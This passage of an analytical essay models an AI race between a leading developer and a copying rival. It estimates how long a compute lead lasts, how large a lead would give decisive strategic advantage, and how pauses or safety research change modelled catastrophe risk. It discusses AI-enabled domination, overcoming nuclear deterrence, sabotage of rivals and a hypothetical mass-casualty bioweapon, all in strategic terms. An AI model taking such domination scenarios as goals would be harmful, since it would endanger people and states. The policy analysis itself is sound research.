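The most direct test of whether a rival is copying would be to see how its speed changes when the leader has less to copy. In the 100-point example, the copying rival's monthly gain falls from 16.7 points to 7.5 within six months of the leader's halt, while a rival that did all its own research would not slow down. A copying rival should also speed up after the leader makes a large advance and slow down as it closes the gap, so even without a halt, a long enough record of both sides' progress could help distinguish a copying rival from an independent one. The rival's compute would have to stay on trend, since a chip shortage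 could also slow it down.

A leader can run a weaker version of this test by keeping a model private. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so most rivals couldn't collect its outputs. If those rivals match it after their usual lag, they probably don't depend much on distilling the best model. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in cyber skills the same month, and rivals could have distilled that instead. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to learn from.

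Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that permanently losing access to the models they copy would set Chinese labs back only temporarily. Independent labs would suffer most, while large technology companies could use their own data. If the setback is only temporary, the rival's own research is strong, and a leader that slowed down too much could still lose its lead. Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead implies a much weaker rival, but it assumes that China also loses access to smuggled and offshore chips, so it doesn't isolate the effect of copying.

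Chips may matter more than methods, whether those methods are shared or particular to one developer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that growth in training compute drove most advances at the frontier, and that both kinds of methods contributed only modestly. Better methods helped most below the frontier, where they lowered the cost of existing capabilities. On this evidence, a rival could come close to the leader with copied methods and few chips, but it would probably need much more compute to pass it.

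## How long does the lead have to last?

The time a rival takes to catch up is often the wrong deadline, because the leader may lose the ability to defend itself years earlier, or may finish what it set out to do while it is still ahead. In the eight-year example, the leader starts with a tenfold lead and triples its effective compute each year, while the rival quadruples its own. How much of those eight years the leader can use depends on what it needs the lead for.

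### Margins, milestones and fixed dangers

Under the exponential formula, a leader that needs three times its rival's effective compute to defend itself has only 4.2 years before its lead becomes too small. If it needs five times as much, it has 2.4 years, and if it needs nine times as much, it has about four months.

The required ratio could also be below one. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, mentions that an attacker normally needs three to five times as many troops to dislodge an entrenched army. If AI favoured defenders to the same degree, the leader would be safe until the rival had three times as much effective compute as the leader. That would take 11.8 years, almost four years longer than the rival needs to draw level.

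Sometimes all that matters is who reaches a milestone first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, assuming that the winner will dominate the loser in every domain. In such a race, the leader wins if the milestone lies below the level at which the rival would overtake it. In this example, that level is about 6,600 times the leader's present level.

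| Milestone / leader's present level | Leader arrives after | Rival arrives after | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 3.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 5.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 6.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 10,000 | 8.4 years | 8.3 years | rival wins by a month |

The last column is also the longest total delay the leader can have and still reach the milestone first. If the milestone is 1,000 times above the leader's present level, that leaves only about four months for extra precautions. Nobody knows where AGI lies on this scale, so a leader that plans to slow down near the end may have no time left to do so.

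Other dangers depend only on when the rival reaches a fixed level of ability. A leader that moves at 90% of the rival's speed and has a forward lag of six months stays ahead for five years, but in six months the rival can do everything the leader can do today. If the leader sped up, it wouldn't delay that date, and might bring it forward if the rival learns by copying.

The leader can use its lead to prepare. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, use the term "critical period" for the time between a large developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to others as costs fall. For a single rival, the last column of the table gives the length of this period. For example, a leader that finds a dangerous capability after 2.1 years has 1.2 years to build defences before the rival has it too. Slowing down before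 finding the capability leaves the leader less time to prepare, but slowing down afterwards does not.

Whether a year is enough depends on the danger. Heim and Pilz suggest that a developer with better models could find and fix software vulnerabilities before others can exploit them with weaker models. But in biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that even a superior model doesn't help. In such cases they recommend acting early to delay the spread of the capability, for instance by controlling access to compute.

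### How large a lead is decisive?

Reaching a milestone first settles the contest only if the winner can then stop the loser. That takes what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is an advantage large enough for world domination. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the holder must also be able to keep its position indefinitely. Pimpale's more practical test, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, is whether an actor could keep advancing its own technology while stopping everyone else from developing anything stronger, and whether it would plausibly be willing to do so.

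A reckless rival may need a smaller lead to dominate than a cautious leader would, because it is willing to use more methods. Pimpale gives the example of a biological weapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a select few. A terrorist group might be prepared to use it, but a democracy would not.

Kokotajlo estimates that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. He takes the 30-year lead that would have been decisive in the industrial era and divides it by 10 to 100, based on Christiano's remark that he expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution but to move that many times faster. To support the 30-year figure, Kokotajlo borrows chess's Elo ratings, under which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He reckons that Germany in 1939 would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of about 1910. Similar gaps opened at sea, where iron-hulled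 steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

The division by 10 to 100 is the weakest step. Kokotajlo called the result a guess in the discussion under *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* and hoped that someone would find data to test it, but still defends the 30-year premise.

Kokotajlo's lead is a forward lag, which in the tenfold example starts at 1.66 years and shrinks by about 0.21 years each year. If a lead of 0.3 years is decisive, the leader keeps a decisive advantage for six and a half years. If the lead must be at least a year, the advantage lasts a little over three years, and if it must be at least three years, the leader has no decisive advantage even at the start. Epoch AI measured an average gap of about four months between closed and open-weight models in early 2026. A lead of that length would be decisive only if progress were at least 90 times as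 fast as in the industrial era.

Aschenbrenner reaches similar figures from one war, the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition did not clearly outnumber Iraq's forces, but its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice.

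Neither Iraq in 1991 nor the countries in Kokotajlo's examples had nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a decisive advantage may require a lead large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and that such a lead would be hard to establish. Pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it, and the follower can use the leader's models. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could overcome deterrence by locating submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for each missile.

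Even if all of that worked in principle, the attacker would have to be almost certain of it in advance. Rodriguez, in the notes to a podcast interview, reports the view that such certainty is nearly impossible because nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real target. A strike that was 95% effective could still leave the victim with enough weapons to retaliate. This objection seems strong when the attacker is the cautious leader, which would be less likely than its rival to take such a gamble.

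The early Cold War supports that reading. As Pimpale recounts, for some years after 1945 only the United States had usable atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and senior officers and others urged a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. President Eisenhower refused because it would kill so many people. The United States let its lead expire and then lived with an armed rival.

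Winning a war may not be enough either. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet failed to impose the governments it wanted. Iraq therefore supports both sides of the argument. Stopping others from building dangerous AI would be easier than governing them, but enforcing such a ban for decades might still take a good deal of control.

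The countries or companies trailing the leader could also combine against it. Kokotajlo replies that AI research is hard to share across a coalition because it depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He adds that a coalition that succeeded would be another project with a decisive advantage. His first point is weaker if progress depends mainly on compute, since partners can pool chips without sharing every idea.

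Rivals might also try to stop the leader before the race ends. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a government facing permanent subordination could accept even the risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Pimpale adds that AI development is currently vulnerable to cyberattack and physical attack. A leader that looked likely to win could therefore lose its lead to sabotage long before any date calculated from growth rates.

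### Spending the lead on safety

A cautious leader may want the lead only for the time to make its systems safe, not to dominate anyone. Aschenbrenner describes this as "cashing in" part of the lead, perhaps by delaying for six months during a rapid acceleration. A leader two years ahead could delay that long and stay ahead, but one with only a two-month lead would lose it.

Gan estimates what the leader gets for its time. The scenario is the 18-month one described earlier, with the rival that needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. In this model, each side's monthly risk of catastrophe is

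(risk of use + risk per step · speed) · e^(−S)

The risk of use comes from running AI at its present capability, so it accumulates for as long as the leader stays at that level. The risk per step comes from training a stronger AI whose properties are not yet known. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the usual 5% of compute adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the risk at any given capability level and speed by 64%. If the leader pauses and moves its capability research compute to safety, the safety share rises to 55% and S grows about 2.2 times as fast. Twelve months of this cuts the same risk by almost 90%.

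The table shows the results when only the leader changes its behaviour and the rival keeps racing. The last column drops an assumption about how the danger ends, which the next part of this section explains.

| Leader's policy | Probability of catastrophe | Part that comes from the rival's AI | Probability if each side's danger lasts until it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
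| 12-month pause, compute goes to safety | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| 12-month pause, compute goes to customers | 71% | 18 points | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| Research with older models | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 47 points | 99% |

The risk levels depend on the AI Futures Project's judgment that a single developer at full speed would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance were 25%, a full-speed race between the two sides would carry a risk of 28% instead of 80%. The differences between policies are more informative than the levels. A pause that only gives customers more compute lowers the risk by nine percentage points, so most of the benefit of the 12-month safety pause comes from the research the leader does during it.

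The last two policies backfire when the leader has a rival. Under the first, a ceiling on monthly risk, the leader slows down just enough to stay below the limit and moves the freed compute into safety research. Under the second, it does its research with models from a fixed number of months earlier. Without a rival, the ceiling lowers the risk from 75% to 65%, and using older models lowers it to 68%. With the rival racing, the ceiling raises the risk from 80% to 97%, and using older models raises it to 87%.

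They fail because they slow the leader late. Gan places three quarters of the full-speed risk in the second half of the capability scale, which a leader at full speed crosses in three months. A risk ceiling has little effect while the risk is low and slows the leader most in that second half. Using old models also holds the leader back most when new ones are improving fastest. The rival, which in this model learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed, then has time to catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

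Yet the leader stays ahead under both rules, with the rival always at least 1.5 months from catching up under the ceiling and 3.9 months under the rule on older models. The 12-month safety pause uses up the whole lead, so the rival is just catching up when the leader restarts, but the pause has by far the lowest risk of the six policies. How much of the lead a policy preserves is therefore a poor basis for a regulator to choose among them.

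But an early pause isn't always best. Gan also runs a version in which the same progress takes 36 months at full speed. In that version, the leader does best to wait until almost month 15 to pause, and the risk is 49% instead of 29%.

### How much time does safety need?

Pausing for more than 12 months would lower the risk in the 18-month scenario, but a leader that pauses alone for that long lets the rival overtake it. If both sides paused together, the risk would fall to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. If the leader instead made copying harder and halved its rate, the risk would fall to 25% even with a 12-month pause. Slower copying would also let the leader pause alone for 15.2 months, which would lower the risk further, to 18%.

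The companion paper on deadlines examines whether the leader can meet a safety target within its lead. Gan assumes a ceiling of roughly 1% risk per month. Without any safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the leader has to halve it almost six times. If the leader puts all of its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months, so a 12-month lead gives the leader 30 months in total.

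This leaves some slack, but only if safety research is about as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured that. At half the assumed productivity, the leader would need at least 34 months to meet the target, and so a lead of more than 16 months, even if it spent no compute on building the systems the research is meant to protect.

A leader with more chips can meet the ceiling without slowing down at the end if it starts late, as described earlier, and follows its original path using a smaller share of its chips. In Gan's version, the leader puts all of its compute into safety research before it starts. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the risk is 8%. That figure covers only the leader's own AI, since the rival enters the calculation only as a deadline.

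### What if the danger does not end with the winner?

The 29% figure depends on the danger from both sides ending as soon as one of them builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan suggests that such an AI, if it is still under control, could help make its successors safe. That might protect the winner, but it doesn't explain why the loser's AI would stop being dangerous. Gan supposes that the winner might stop that danger through some kind of defensive intervention, but acknowledges that this is an assumption, not a result of the model. The winner would need at least part of a decisive strategic advantage to intervene, so every objection to Kokotajlo's estimate applies here too.

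If the leader can't or won't intervene, the rival completes its own dangerous period. The probability of catastrophe is then 99% in a full-speed race, 94% with the 12-month safety pause, 99% with the risk ceiling, and 97% with the rule on older models. The pause still makes the leader's own AI much safer, but the rival's AI is likely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

The assumption that the first arrival ends the danger also changes how the policies rank. A leader that puts 25% of its compute into safety needs to put only 0.85% into capability research to stay ahead until the end. The risk under this policy is 67% with or without the assumption, because both sides finish at almost the same time, in about month 47. That is much higher than the risk under the pause if the assumption holds, but much lower if it doesn't. A slow leader gives the rival less to copy, so the rival also takes longer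 and learns more about safety before it finishes.

Without an intervention, the rival's safety research matters more than the length of the lead. If the rival learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the risk with the 12-month pause would fall from 94% to 62%. If it kept its slower safety research programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would fall to 47%. In a full-speed race, the risk would be 94% in both cases, since neither side would have time to learn enough.
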